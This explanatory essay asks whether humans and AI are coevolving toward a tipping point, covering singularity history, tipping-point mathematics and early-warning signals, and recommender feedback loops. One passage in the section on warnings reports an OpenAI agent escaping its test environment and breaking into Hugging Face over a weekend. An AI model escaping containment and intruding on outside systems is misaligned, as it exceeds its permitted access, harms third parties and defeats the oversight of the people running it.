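# Are humans and machines evolving toward a tipping point, and could AI change suddenly without warning?

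## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

The forecast that humans and machines are evolving toward a tipping point has three parts. The first is that artificial intelligence (AI) and the people who build and use it shape each other's development, as two species do in what biologists call coevolution. The second is that this joint process will at some point pass a threshold beyond which change is abrupt and hard to reverse. The third is that this may happen with little or no warning. People often combine the parts under names such as "the singularity" or "the intelligence explosion", but no single author seems to have put forward all three. The oldest part dates from 1863, and several of the people who hold one part leave out or deny another.

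### Three claims that come apart

In coevolution, two populations or systems each change the conditions that select or shape the other. Spammers and spam filters have coevolved for decades without reaching a tipping point. Spammers reword their messages to get past the filters, engineers adjust the filters to the new wording, and the spammers reword again.

A tipping point, in the strict sense, is a threshold at which a small further change in conditions, or a small shock, moves a system to a different lasting state. For example, a canoe rights itself if the paddler leans a little, but past a certain angle it capsizes and stays capsized after the paddler stops leaning. This tipping point involves no coevolution, and it comes with warning, because anyone who has paddled a canoe knows roughly where the angle lies.

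A change can be surprising without being fast or crossing a threshold. Suppose a laboratory improves its AI models a little every month, crosses no threshold, and publishes nothing for two years. Outsiders will still be astonished when it releases them.

The distinction matters because people often use evidence for one part of the claim to support another. For example, people's dependence on AI assistants is relevant to coevolution, but it doesn't show whether that dependence has a tipping point. Someone can also accept that change may be very rapid without accepting that there is a threshold. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists writing, the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet among the events that came closest to a true break in history. It argues that none was one, because each was a rapid shift that societies eventually learned to govern.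 This record is somewhat reassuring about ordinary cases but is weaker evidence about extreme ones, since a break that no society could absorb would have left no historians to record it. Makrehchi acknowledges that AI carries tail risks of this kind.

### What "sudden" can mean

"Sudden change" can mean three different things, and simple arithmetic distinguishes them. Suppose a measure of AI ability has risen by 10 points a year and stood at 100 last year. On that trend, it would be 110 today. If a new model scores 150, it is 40 points above the trend, or four years ahead at the old rate. This jump above the earlier trend is a discontinuity, usually measured in years of progress.

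Now suppose that no model jumps, but the yearly gain rises from 10 points to 20 and stays there. This is acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate of progress. After five years, the measure is 50 points, or five years, ahead of the old trend. An institution that checks only once every five years will see what looks like a jump.

The remaining case is a gradual change that people notice late. Something that doubles every year takes ten years to grow from a thousandth of its final size to the whole, and it stays below an eighth for the first seven. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports an extreme version that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on advanced AI for decades, gave to Business Insider. In his example, someone falling into a large black hole crosses its event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing returns, and everything seems the same as before. A point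 of no return can pass unnoticed, so a calm present is poor evidence that none has passed.

### What the trends measure

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. *Training* sets these numbers. Developers give the model examples, or let it attempt tasks and score the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly after each round so that later outputs score better. *Scale* means the size of this effort, chiefly the compute (the amount of calculation) and data used. Developers choose the scale before training, but they learn in detail what the model can do only by testing it, and much of the argument about whether AI could change without warning concerns this gap in their knowledge.

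The tests are mostly *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Models too weak for a benchmark all score near zero, and models too strong for it all score near the maximum, so it can measure progress only between those extremes.

Two measures are designed to address this problem. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time, and reads off the task length at which the curve passes, say, 50%. A one-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. The model may finish them in minutes, and it can't necessarily do every job that takes a person an hour. The research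 institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model by finding the values that best fit all the published results together. Because different models share some benchmarks, even two models that were never tested on the same one can be placed on a single scale. The units are arbitrary, so the useful information is in the slope of the index over time.

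Such measures make it possible to test whether a change is sudden. Makrehchi proposes a test of this kind, in which AI counts as developing like an ordinary technology as long as simple models of scale keep predicting its performance. Abrupt prediction failures across many fields would be evidence against that view. The test detects jumps well but would be slower to detect a mild acceleration, because forecasters can adjust their curves to fit it for some time.

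### Without warning to whom?

A warning is evidence, available to a given observer before a change, that makes the change likely enough to act on. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, briefed officials in Washington on an unreleased model named Astra. The company's researchers had known about the model for some time, the officials learned of it next, and most of the public could only wait for the release. Astra might therefore have come without warning for most of the public, but not for the researchers.

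Laboratories are not always the first to know what their own AI systems have done, however. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), the intrusion ran over a weekend, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the agent as its own only days later.

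Whether a change is sudden depends on where it happens as well as who observes it. Axios adds that even if AI's abilities grew explosively inside the laboratories, daily life could take far longer to transform, because companies must redesign their work and governments must acquire expertise. A change can therefore be sudden for one firm's researchers and still give a school or a court some years of notice.

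### From Butler to Kurzweil

Coevolution is the oldest part of the claim. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". He proposed that usefulness to man had done for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. Machines needed people to fuel them, repair them and build their successors, and people could no longer live as they did without machines. Butler expected humans to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and probably to be well treated. He thought this would happen gradually, with machines gaining ground "day by day" and reaching supremacy "in the course of ages". The letter ends with a mock-solemn call to destroy every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, the mischief is already done. On this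 view, the point of no return might already have passed without anyone noticing. The computer scientist Edward Lee has since developed the idea of coevolution in a book.

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, about how technology was advancing faster and faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. It is Ulam's summary from memory, and it concerns technology and ways of life in general and does not mention intelligent machines. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) credits von Neumann with first conceiving the singularity,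 which is fair for the word but doubtful for its present meaning.

That meaning owes more to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for the threshold: a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His abstract opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so he did not offer the idea mainly as a cause for alarm. Once the explosion begins, the machines improve one another without human involvement, so the mechanism is not coevolution.

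The third part, the missing warning, is clearest in the work of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of a runaway and wrote of its trigger: "The precipitating event will likely be unexpected -- perhaps even to the researchers involved." He imagined them protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. But he also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed symptoms to watch for: automation of increasingly high-level work, radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster, and the notion of a singularity growing familiar. So he expected decades of warning that something was coming, but perhaps no warning of the day it would happen. Much of the later disagreement over "no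 warning" comes from people who have only one of these two kinds of warning in mind.

Vinge also comes closest to holding all three parts of the claim. Besides AI, he described an alternative route to the threshold that he thought was probably easier. He called it intelligence amplification, where people and computers grow more capable as a team, and he cited the biologist Lynn Margulis on mutualism (partnership between species) as a driving force of evolution. But his surprised researchers appear in the passage on the runaway, and he did not argue that human–machine partnership itself makes crossing the threshold hard to foresee.

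Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, returned coevolution to the centre of the claim, but he thought the change could be predicted. *The Singularity is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a coming period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". Human and machine intelligence would merge, as the next step in their coevolution. The prediction assumes that information technology grows exponentially at a predictable rate, as MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) summarises it. Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045, four decades after his book, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*.

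Kurzweil's picture also has a mathematical weakness. An exponential curve has no "knee" where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical, though he placed the present near one. It grows by the same percentage every year, and the apparent bend moves along the curve when one rescales the vertical axis. An exponential also has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because it is finite at every date, whereas the function 1/(*T* − *t*) grows without limit as the time *t* approaches *T*. Steady exponential growth can change a society enormously, but a threshold would have to come from something else.

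### "Singularity" and "tipping point" in 2026

In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to speak of the singularity as something already happening. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July. Axios reports that Elon Musk had been making the same argument since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred to speak of "the AI exponential". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes Altman as saying as early as June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon".

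Whether they are right depends heavily on how the singularity is defined, and they do not share a definition. Axios describes it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition, any real contribution by AI to AI research might qualify. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, gave TechCentral a more demanding definition, in which systems improve their own capabilities so rapidly that progress becomes difficult to predict, understand or control. Rosman does not think this has happened. When asked whether we have arrived, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and author of a standard AI textbook, answered "No, and nor does Altman", since Altman's own forecasts put the necessary abilities years away.

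The stricter definition is the relevant one for a threshold, and by that definition the announcements claim more than the evidence supports. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, which then improve it further. This is still incomplete because, according to Axios, people still select the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Musk pointed instead to newly solved mathematical problems and to AI systems that had hacked outside computers. The solved problems are evidence of ability, while the hacking concerns control. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, told Live Science that the Hugging Face affair showed a badly isolated test environment more than a technological tipping point. Klainerman, a mathematician, makes the general sceptical argument that existing systems can improve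 parts of their own machinery under human direction, but that a self-sustaining process is a radically different achievement. He describes the gap fairly, but his argument does not establish how wide it is or how quickly it might close.

"Tipping point" has been used more loosely. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article that followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation, is about the industry's growing alarm and the struggle to turn warnings into action, so opinion and policy are what may be tipping. Two weeks later, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from AI pioneers about a threshold in the technology itself, beyond which the chance to respond may be lost. These are different systems, with different states before and after, and neither headline specifies what would hold the new state in place once the push that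 caused it had stopped.

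## What is a tipping point, and which kinds give no warning?

A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Tipping happens when the system fails to return. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished three mechanisms, with the climate as their main example. In *bifurcation-induced tipping*, conditions change slowly until the stable state no longer exists (a bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states). In *noise-induced tipping*, the stable state stays where it is, but random fluctuations carry the system out of it. In *rate-induced tipping*, the stable state moves too fast for the system to keep up. The mechanism strongly affects whether anyone could see a tipping point coming, because researchers derived the standard statistical warnings for bifurcations.

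A short equation is enough to show how these mechanisms differ:

dx/dt = μ − x²

Here x is the state of the system, μ is the conditions around it, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. For example, x might be the clarity of a lake, and μ might fall as farms upstream use more fertiliser. If μ is positive, x stops changing at two values, √μ and −√μ. Above √μ, x falls, and between the two values it rises, so √μ is a stable state. Below −√μ, x falls without limit, so −√μ is the edge. The system is like a ball in a valley whose floor is at √μ and whose rim is at −√μ.

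The equation leaves out where x ends up after it crosses the rim. Including a second stable state requires a cubic term, as in dx/dt = x − x³ + φ, an example from *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of tipping in the Earth system. While φ is between about −0.385 and 0.385, this system is bistable, meaning it has two stable states under the same conditions. If φ rises past 0.385, the lower state vanishes and x jumps to the upper one. Bringing φ back to 0.38 doesn't undo the jump, because the upper state persists until φ falls below −0.385. This is called hysteresis, in which a shift reverses only after conditions have gone back well past the point where it happened.

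### A slow approach to the edge

Suppose fertiliser use grows, so that μ falls slowly towards zero. The stable state and the edge move towards each other, meet at zero and vanish. Well before they meet, the lake recovers more slowly from disturbances. If a storm pushes x a small distance d away from √μ, x then moves at a speed of μ − (√μ + d)², which equals −2√μ·d − d². For small d the last term is negligible, so the disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2√μ. This rate falls to zero as μ does, an effect physicists call *critical slowing down*.

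It is hard to push a lake and time its recovery, but the weather pushes it constantly. As μ falls, the effect of each push fades more slowly, so the effects accumulate and successive readings become more alike. If this random noise is weak and has strength σ, the variance of x (its average squared distance from its mean) is σ²/(4√μ), and the correlation between readings one time unit apart is exp(−2√μ).

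| μ | Stable state | Recovery rate | Variance | Correlation, one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25σ² | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.25σ² | 0.67 |

The variance rises fivefold between the first row and the last, and the correlation nearly fivefold. Rising variance and correlation are the classic early-warning signals, which Scheffer and colleagues set out in the journal Nature in 2009. They are useful because an observer can calculate both from a record of x alone, without knowing μ or the equation.

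The signals do work in the laboratory under suitable conditions. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long duct with air flowing through it. At a heater power of about 600 watts, the duct abruptly goes from near silence to loud, self-sustaining oscillation, a kind of instability that can destroy rocket engines. They raised the voltage at various speeds and recorded the air pressure 10,000 times a second. The correlation between successive readings rose well before the oscillation began, but the variance started to rise only almost at the onset. The warning time also shrank as they raised the voltage faster, following an inverse power law, so at very fast rates it might be too short for anyone to act. Even with a true bifurcation and very frequent measurements, one of the two classic signals came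 late, and the usefulness of the other depended on raising the voltage slowly.

### Chance escapes

Now hold μ fixed, so that no bifurcation approaches. The noise can still carry the ball over the rim, and the question is how long this takes. The standard answer is a formula named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers, which Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, give in general form. It depends on the height of the barrier between floor and rim, which is (4/3)μ^(3/2) here, and on how sharply the ground curves at each. For the equation above, the expected waiting time is about

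(π/√μ) · exp(8μ^(3/2)/(3σ²))

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the expected wait is roughly 135,000 time units. With σ = 0.7, it is about 725, so a 40% increase in noise shortens the wait by a factor of nearly 190.

The recovery rate, variance and correlation show no trend before such an escape, because they depend on μ and σ, which are constant. An escape requires an unusual run of pushes in the same direction, and since the pushes are independent, past ones don't help predict the next. The chance of an escape in the next time unit is the same whether the system has stayed in its valley for ten units or ten thousand. Ashwin and colleagues call this kind of tipping "intrinsically unpredictable".

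That description is too strong, because the risk can be estimated even though the date can't be predicted. Someone who knows μ and σ can calculate that the expected wait is 725 units, not 135,000, and prepare accordingly. Vinge likewise expected people to have notice that the singularity was coming, but perhaps not to know its date.

In practice, noise and a slow change in conditions act together, and the danger can then grow much faster than the signals. If σ is again 0.5 and μ falls from 1 to 0.5, the variance rises by about 41% and the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.24. An observer with a short record could easily miss these changes, yet the expected wait falls from about 135,000 time units to about 190. A noisy system will usually leave its valley long before μ reaches zero, without producing the large signals in the last row of the table.

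A single large shock from outside can also tip a system. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) treats this as a fourth mechanism, *shock-induced tipping*, with a forest lost to a megafire as an example. The system's own fluctuations contain no precursor of the shock, although a fire service might have other evidence, such as a dry summer.

### A state that moves too fast

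Rate-induced tipping is the least intuitive mechanism because it needs neither noise nor the loss of a stable state. In peat soils, for example, microbes release heat as they break down the peat, and the soil settles into a stable state at any fixed air temperature. But Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, describe a model in which the soil releases a sharp burst of carbon if the air warms faster than a critical rate, but not if the same warming is spread over a longer time.

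Ashwin and colleagues' simplest example turns the earlier equation upside down and makes its states slide:

dx/dt = (x + rt)² − μ

Freeze the clock at any moment and there is a stable state at −rt − √μ, with the same recovery rate of 2√μ as ever. As time runs, this state moves at speed r, and x has to chase it. To see whether x can keep up, define y = x + rt, which measures position relative to the moving valley. Then

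dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

If r is smaller than μ, y has a stable value at −√(μ − r), so x follows the valley at a constant lag. With μ = 1 and r = 0.75, for example, x trails half a unit behind the valley floor, and its distance from the edge has shrunk from 2 to 1. If r exceeds μ, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so x escapes no matter where it started, even though no stable state has disappeared.

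The same paper shows that a small difference in the speed of a change can determine whether a system tips. In a simple model of the Earth's temperature, which balances sunlight against outgoing heat, the researchers changed how strongly the planet reflects sunlight, using the same start and end settings in two runs. When a parameter that controls the speed of the change was 0.18 per year, the temperature wobbled and then settled, but at 0.19 it ran away.

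Researchers have disagreed about whether the classic signals would warn of this. Ashwin and colleagues argued that there is no reason to expect them to, because stability does not change. They made an exception for steady drift, and the equation for y shows why, since it is the bifurcation equation with μ − r in place of μ. If r rises slowly from 0 to 0.96 while μ stays at 1, the system passes through the same values as in the table, and the signals rise as they would before a bifurcation. If r jumps from 0 to 1.1, there is no gradual approach during which the signals could rise.

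Ritchie and Sieber tested a harder case, in which the valley moves a fixed distance, fastest in the middle, and then stops. They set μ to 1, chose a speed slightly below the critical one and added a little noise, so that about 36% of runs escaped. When the valley was moving fastest, the correlation had only just begun to rise, and the variance didn't rise noticeably until later. But escapes were delayed too. They were most likely about 1.5 time units after the moment of greatest speed, and by then both signals were rising.

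This refutes the general claim that the signals must be absent, but it offers limited practical reassurance. Ritchie and Sieber calculated the signals from the full probability distribution, which amounts to watching a huge number of identical systems at once. An observer with a single history would have to estimate them from a window of recent readings. The rise lasts 1.5 time units in a system that normally recovers in half a unit, which leaves little room for such a window. Fang and colleagues still treat the classic signals as unsuitable for rate-induced tipping, as do Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes.

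A system can survive a brief burst of change at a speed it could not survive indefinitely. In Ritchie and Sieber's model, the valley can reach a peak speed of 3 before the system tips, three times the limit for a drift that never stops.

### False alarms and silent collapses

Much of the historical evidence for early-warning signals comes from systems known to have tipped. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that selecting systems this way can produce misleading evidence. They simulated systems that were not approaching a bifurcation and kept only the runs that happened to collapse by chance. Before collapsing, these runs tended to show what looked like early-warning signals. Someone who studies only famous collapses will therefore tend to find apparent warnings even if every collapse was an accident. The prosecutor's fallacy is the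 mistake of confusing how likely the evidence is if the accused is guilty with how likely the accused is to be guilty given the evidence.

The ecologist John Drake drew a more hopeful conclusion from this: if chance collapses have a typical lead-up, perhaps one could use it to forecast them. In reply, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) repeated the exercise with a system that has only one stable state and so cannot tip, selecting the runs that had wandered unusually far from that state. The same rising variance and correlation appeared, because a system that gets far from its resting point by chance nearly always does so quickly, through a series of steps in one direction, which raises both statistics. The pattern shows that an excursion is under way, but most excursions end with the system back where it began. Even when one ends in a collapse,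 the pattern appears only during the escape itself, which is short compared with the time before it.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash it examined, but that seven other strong rises were not followed by a meltdown. A trader who sold at each signal would have avoided the crashes but missed several good years. Whether such a signal is worth having depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a missed crash, which cannot be determined from the statistics alone.

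More variable weather can also cause false alarms, because it makes a lake's clarity vary more even if the lake is healthy. In the model, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.7 nearly doubles the variance without changing the recovery rate. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore recommend measuring recovery directly where possible. They also warn that a change of instrument can produce a spurious trend. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show early-warning signals although they have no critical transitions.

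The usual signals can also be absent before a collapse, as Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. In a system with several variables, the slowing affects a particular combination of them, so an observer who measures the wrong variable may see none of it. The signals can even reverse if the valley becomes narrower and steeper, instead of flatter, as the system nears the edge, because recovery then speeds up and variance and correlation fall.

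Lakes are the textbook application of early warning signals, but O'Brien, Deb and colleagues found that the signals have limited use on real lake data (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, 2023). Boettiger and Hastings found through simulation that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions (*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, 2012). Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, who are broadly sympathetic to the method, advise treating the signals as evidence that resilience is changing, not as a forecast of when a collapse will come.

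Machine learning has improved on the classic signals in some respects. Researchers simulate many systems, some that tip and some that don't, and train a neural network to tell from early behaviour which will tip. According to the review *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), such detectors can give earlier warning than critical slowing down, and a newer variant trained on bifurcations also works reasonably well on noise- and rate-induced tipping. But they are still prone to false positives, especially on systems unlike those in their training data. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) applies a related method to the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. It trains networks on many simulated histories in which all three mechanisms act together, then uses them to estimate the probability that a single history will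 tip.

These results don't necessarily contradict Boettiger and Hastings. A network trained on thousands of examples may learn to recognise a shallow valley or strong noise, and so estimate the risk of a chance escape without predicting when it will happen. It may also be detecting escapes that have already begun. Either way, the method depends on a simulator that resembles the real system.

### Does AI progress meet the conditions?

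The classic warning signals work only if the system has a stable state it returns to, there is a long series of comparable readings, and the driver changes slowly relative to the system's recovery. Ashwin and colleagues note that there is no reason to assume in advance that a given system meets the last condition. AI progress fits none of these conditions well, and the lack of a stable state is the most fundamental problem.

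A measure of AI ability such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rises year after year, and nothing pulls it back to a resting value. If a quantity grows by a fixed percentage a year and a discovery puts it 10% ahead of its trend, it stays 10% ahead, because growth continues from the new level. Its recovery rate on a logarithmic scale is zero. At that rate, the formulas for the lake give a correlation of 1 and a variance with no limit, the same values as for a system exactly at its tipping point. Steady exponential growth with random shocks would therefore appear to be at a tipping point every year, even with no threshold nearby.

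Subtracting the trend and applying the method to the deviations would make sense if deviations tended to disappear, for example because rival laboratories soon catch up with any leader. But the result depends on subtracting the right trend. If progress accelerates mildly and the analyst subtracts a straight line, the measure will stay on one side of the line for long periods, which alone makes successive deviations more alike. The analyst would then be detecting acceleration, which matters in its own right but doesn't imply a tipping point.

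The data are also sparse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report a rule of thumb that each window needs at least 30 to 50 observations, and detecting a trend takes several windows. If a new leading AI model appeared every two months, filling a single window of 30 would take five years. The Atlantic study that Fang and colleagues describe used sea temperatures and salinity from 1900 to 2020, but AI researchers must keep replacing benchmarks that have become too easy for new models. Even if an index links the old and new benchmarks, each replacement risks creating a spurious trend, just as a change of instrument does.

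The driver in AI is the scale of training, which developers can increase greatly in one step, unlike the nutrients that build up slowly in a lake. Such an abrupt increase leaves no time for critical slowing down to develop, even if there is a threshold to cross.

AI could still tip, but rising variance in benchmark scores would be weak evidence of danger, and steady scores would be equally weak evidence of safety. Machine learning is not a good substitute for these signals, because it would need thousands of simulated histories to train on, some with a tipping point and some without, and nobody has a trustworthy simulator of AI development. Makrehchi's test, which checks whether simple models of scale keep predicting performance, is better suited to growth because it does not assume an equilibrium. However, it detects a break only after the break has begun to show in the data, so it gives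 less notice than an early-warning signal is supposed to.

The mechanisms may still be useful for thinking about AI, even where the statistics aren't. Rate-induced tipping in particular has a counterpart in institutions. A court or a school might adapt to any given level of AI ability if that level held for a few years, but fail to adapt if the levels changed rapidly. If so, the speed of progress would matter more than any threshold in the technology, and slowing down could help even if AI eventually reached the same level. This is only an analogy, and nobody appears to have measured how fast AI would have to improve before a court could no longer adapt.

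The statistical theory is more promising for parts of the human–machine system that rest near an equilibrium. For example, a hospital might log how often its doctors overrule an AI system's advice. With hundreds of decisions a day and only gradual changes in staff and software, the share might hover around a steady value for months. If doctors' independence had two stable levels, as some models of reliance on AI imply, increasingly slow recovery from disturbances could warn of a shift between them. For self-reinforcing AI research, by contrast, the relevant threshold would be between kinds of growth, and locating it requires a model of how research produces further research.

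## In what sense do humans and machines coevolve?

A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, offspring inherit some of that variation, and the variation affects how many offspring each member leaves. In biology, two populations coevolve when both evolve this way and each affects which variants of the other do well. For example, moths with longer tongues get more nectar from deep flowers. A flower slightly too deep for its moth forces the moth to press against the pollen, so deeper flowers leave more seeds. Over many generations, the tongues become longer and the flowers deeper.

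AI systems roughly meet these conditions. They vary, because developers release many models and several versions of each. They inherit a good deal, because developers build new versions from existing code, data and methods. They also undergo selection, because users and companies adopt some and abandon others.

Evolution on the human side is harder to show. For AI to act on people as the flower acts on the moth, it would have to affect who has children. It may already do so slightly, for example through dating apps. But a human generation lasts about 25 years and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so any genetic response would be far too small to detect. Edward Lee, whose book is the fullest statement of the coevolution thesis, accepts that genes are too slow and explains in Communications of the ACM that he means a faster process like cultural evolution, in which people pass on skills,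 habits and ideas. This answers the objection about speed, but it relies on a looser kind of inheritance, because people may alter a habit soon after picking it up, whereas genes pass to children almost unchanged.

### Boats, apps and their designers

Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), in which Lee summarises his book, begins with fishing boats in Brittany. The French philosopher Alain observed that every boat is a copy of another boat, and that a badly made one sinks before anyone can copy it, so one could say that the sea "fashions the boats". The boatbuilders make the changes, but they don't need to know which are good.

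In *Are We In Control?*, a summer-school lecture, Lee (2022) sees software engineers as agents of mutation. The success of a mutation depends less on its technical quality than on whether it spreads. Much of the variation comes from recombination, and Lee compares programmers who reuse each other's code to bacteria that exchange genes. Users select which technologies survive, but technology also changes the users. Lee's example is online advertising, where platforms earn more from people whose clicks they can predict, and so have a reason to make people more predictable.

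Lee (2020), *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines*, claims that natural selection plays at least as big a role in technology as deliberate design. Lee doesn't deny that design matters, but he calls the belief that technology comes entirely from engineers' intentions "digital creationism". Engineers, unlike mutations, do have intentions, but deliberate choice is compatible with evolution, as dog breeding shows. A breeder chooses every mating on purpose, and the breed may still end up with breathing problems that no breeder wanted.

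Researchers could measure how big a role selection plays. Suppose half of all apps hold their users for 10 minutes a day and half for 30, for an average of 20. If users abandon the weaker half and developers copy the stronger half unchanged, the average rises to 30 through selection alone. If users abandon nothing and developers redesign every app to hold users 10 minutes longer, the average also rises to 30, but through design alone. With records of which apps developers copied and how each copy differed from its original, a researcher could separate the two effects using the Price equation, as biologists do. Lee argues from examples instead of such records, so "at least as big" is a plausible guess.

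The guess is probably weaker for the most advanced AI models than for boats. Only a few companies can afford to train these models, and their designers still do a kind of selection by trying many small variants and keeping the best before the public sees any of them.

Lee's mechanism doesn't imply a threshold, since boats and apps can change by small steps indefinitely. In the Futures Podcast interview *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, he argued that a symbiotic coevolution is more likely than AI making humanity obsolete. He comes closest to suggesting a threshold when he remarks that software reproduces "mostly with our help, for now", since reproducing without our help would be a qualitative change.

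### The loop between users and recommenders

A narrower version of coevolution is easier to study. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on recommenders, the algorithms that suggest posts, products, routes or, for chatbots, answers. A company trains its recommender on users' choices, the recommender influences what users choose next, and those choices go into the next round of training. Unlike a librarian or friend, a recommender advises millions of people at once, records what they do, and can change within days in response.

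There is good evidence for parts of this loop. In an experiment on Twitter, one group of users saw the newest posts first while another saw a personalised selection. Personalisation amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties gained more from it than left-wing ones. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. Both cases show algorithms changing what people see or do, but neither shows how those changes then affect the algorithm and, through it, people again.

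Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that examine the whole loop, and these rely mainly on theory and simulation. Researchers outside the platforms usually can't see which recommendations preceded a choice, and don't know how often companies retrain their systems. To measure coevolution, they would need to record the recommendations, the users' reactions and the retraining over many rounds.

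Even so, the simulations are informative. One models software that tells police where to patrol. In a simplified version, two districts have the same amount of crime and start with one recorded crime each. Every day the police send an officer to one district, with odds in proportion to the recorded crimes, and the officer always records one more crime. If the first officer goes north, the odds the next day are two to one in favour of north. After many days the northern share of recorded crime stabilises, with any value between 0% and 100% equally likely. Chance differences in the first days therefore have lasting effects, although the process never crosses a threshold. In the fuller simulation that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, the loop produced a map of crime that did not match the historical data. Its creators proposed a fairly small correction, which lowers the odds of sending officers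 back to a district as their own discoveries enter the data.

Another simulation does contain a threshold. Once the share of drivers using navigation services passed a certain level, the services increased travel times and carbon dioxide emissions. But a tipping point in the strict sense also requires the new state to last, and this congestion might clear if half the drivers switched off their apps. The recommender studies don't address whether people's reliance on AI could persist in this sense. Answering that would require models of skill loss and adoption.

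### Could humans and AI become one individual?

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg take the biology more literally. In a September 2025 opinion piece in the journal PNAS, they asked whether humans and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual". Its opening, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), places the idea among the major transitions in the history of life. In these transitions, autonomous genes, cells or organisms became parts of a larger individual, and selection began to act on the whole. The complex cells that make up all animals and plants arose this way from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. In the human–AI version, people might supply reproduction and energy while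 AI served as the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025).

It is hard to explain how two things that reproduce separately come to reproduce as one. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that outside circumstances can act as scaffolding, forcing them together at first. He illustrates this with an experiment in which two colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, making each well glow yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used two small samples from each of the others to start new ones. When they chose the surviving wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but the yellow communities persisted when they kept the yellowest wells.

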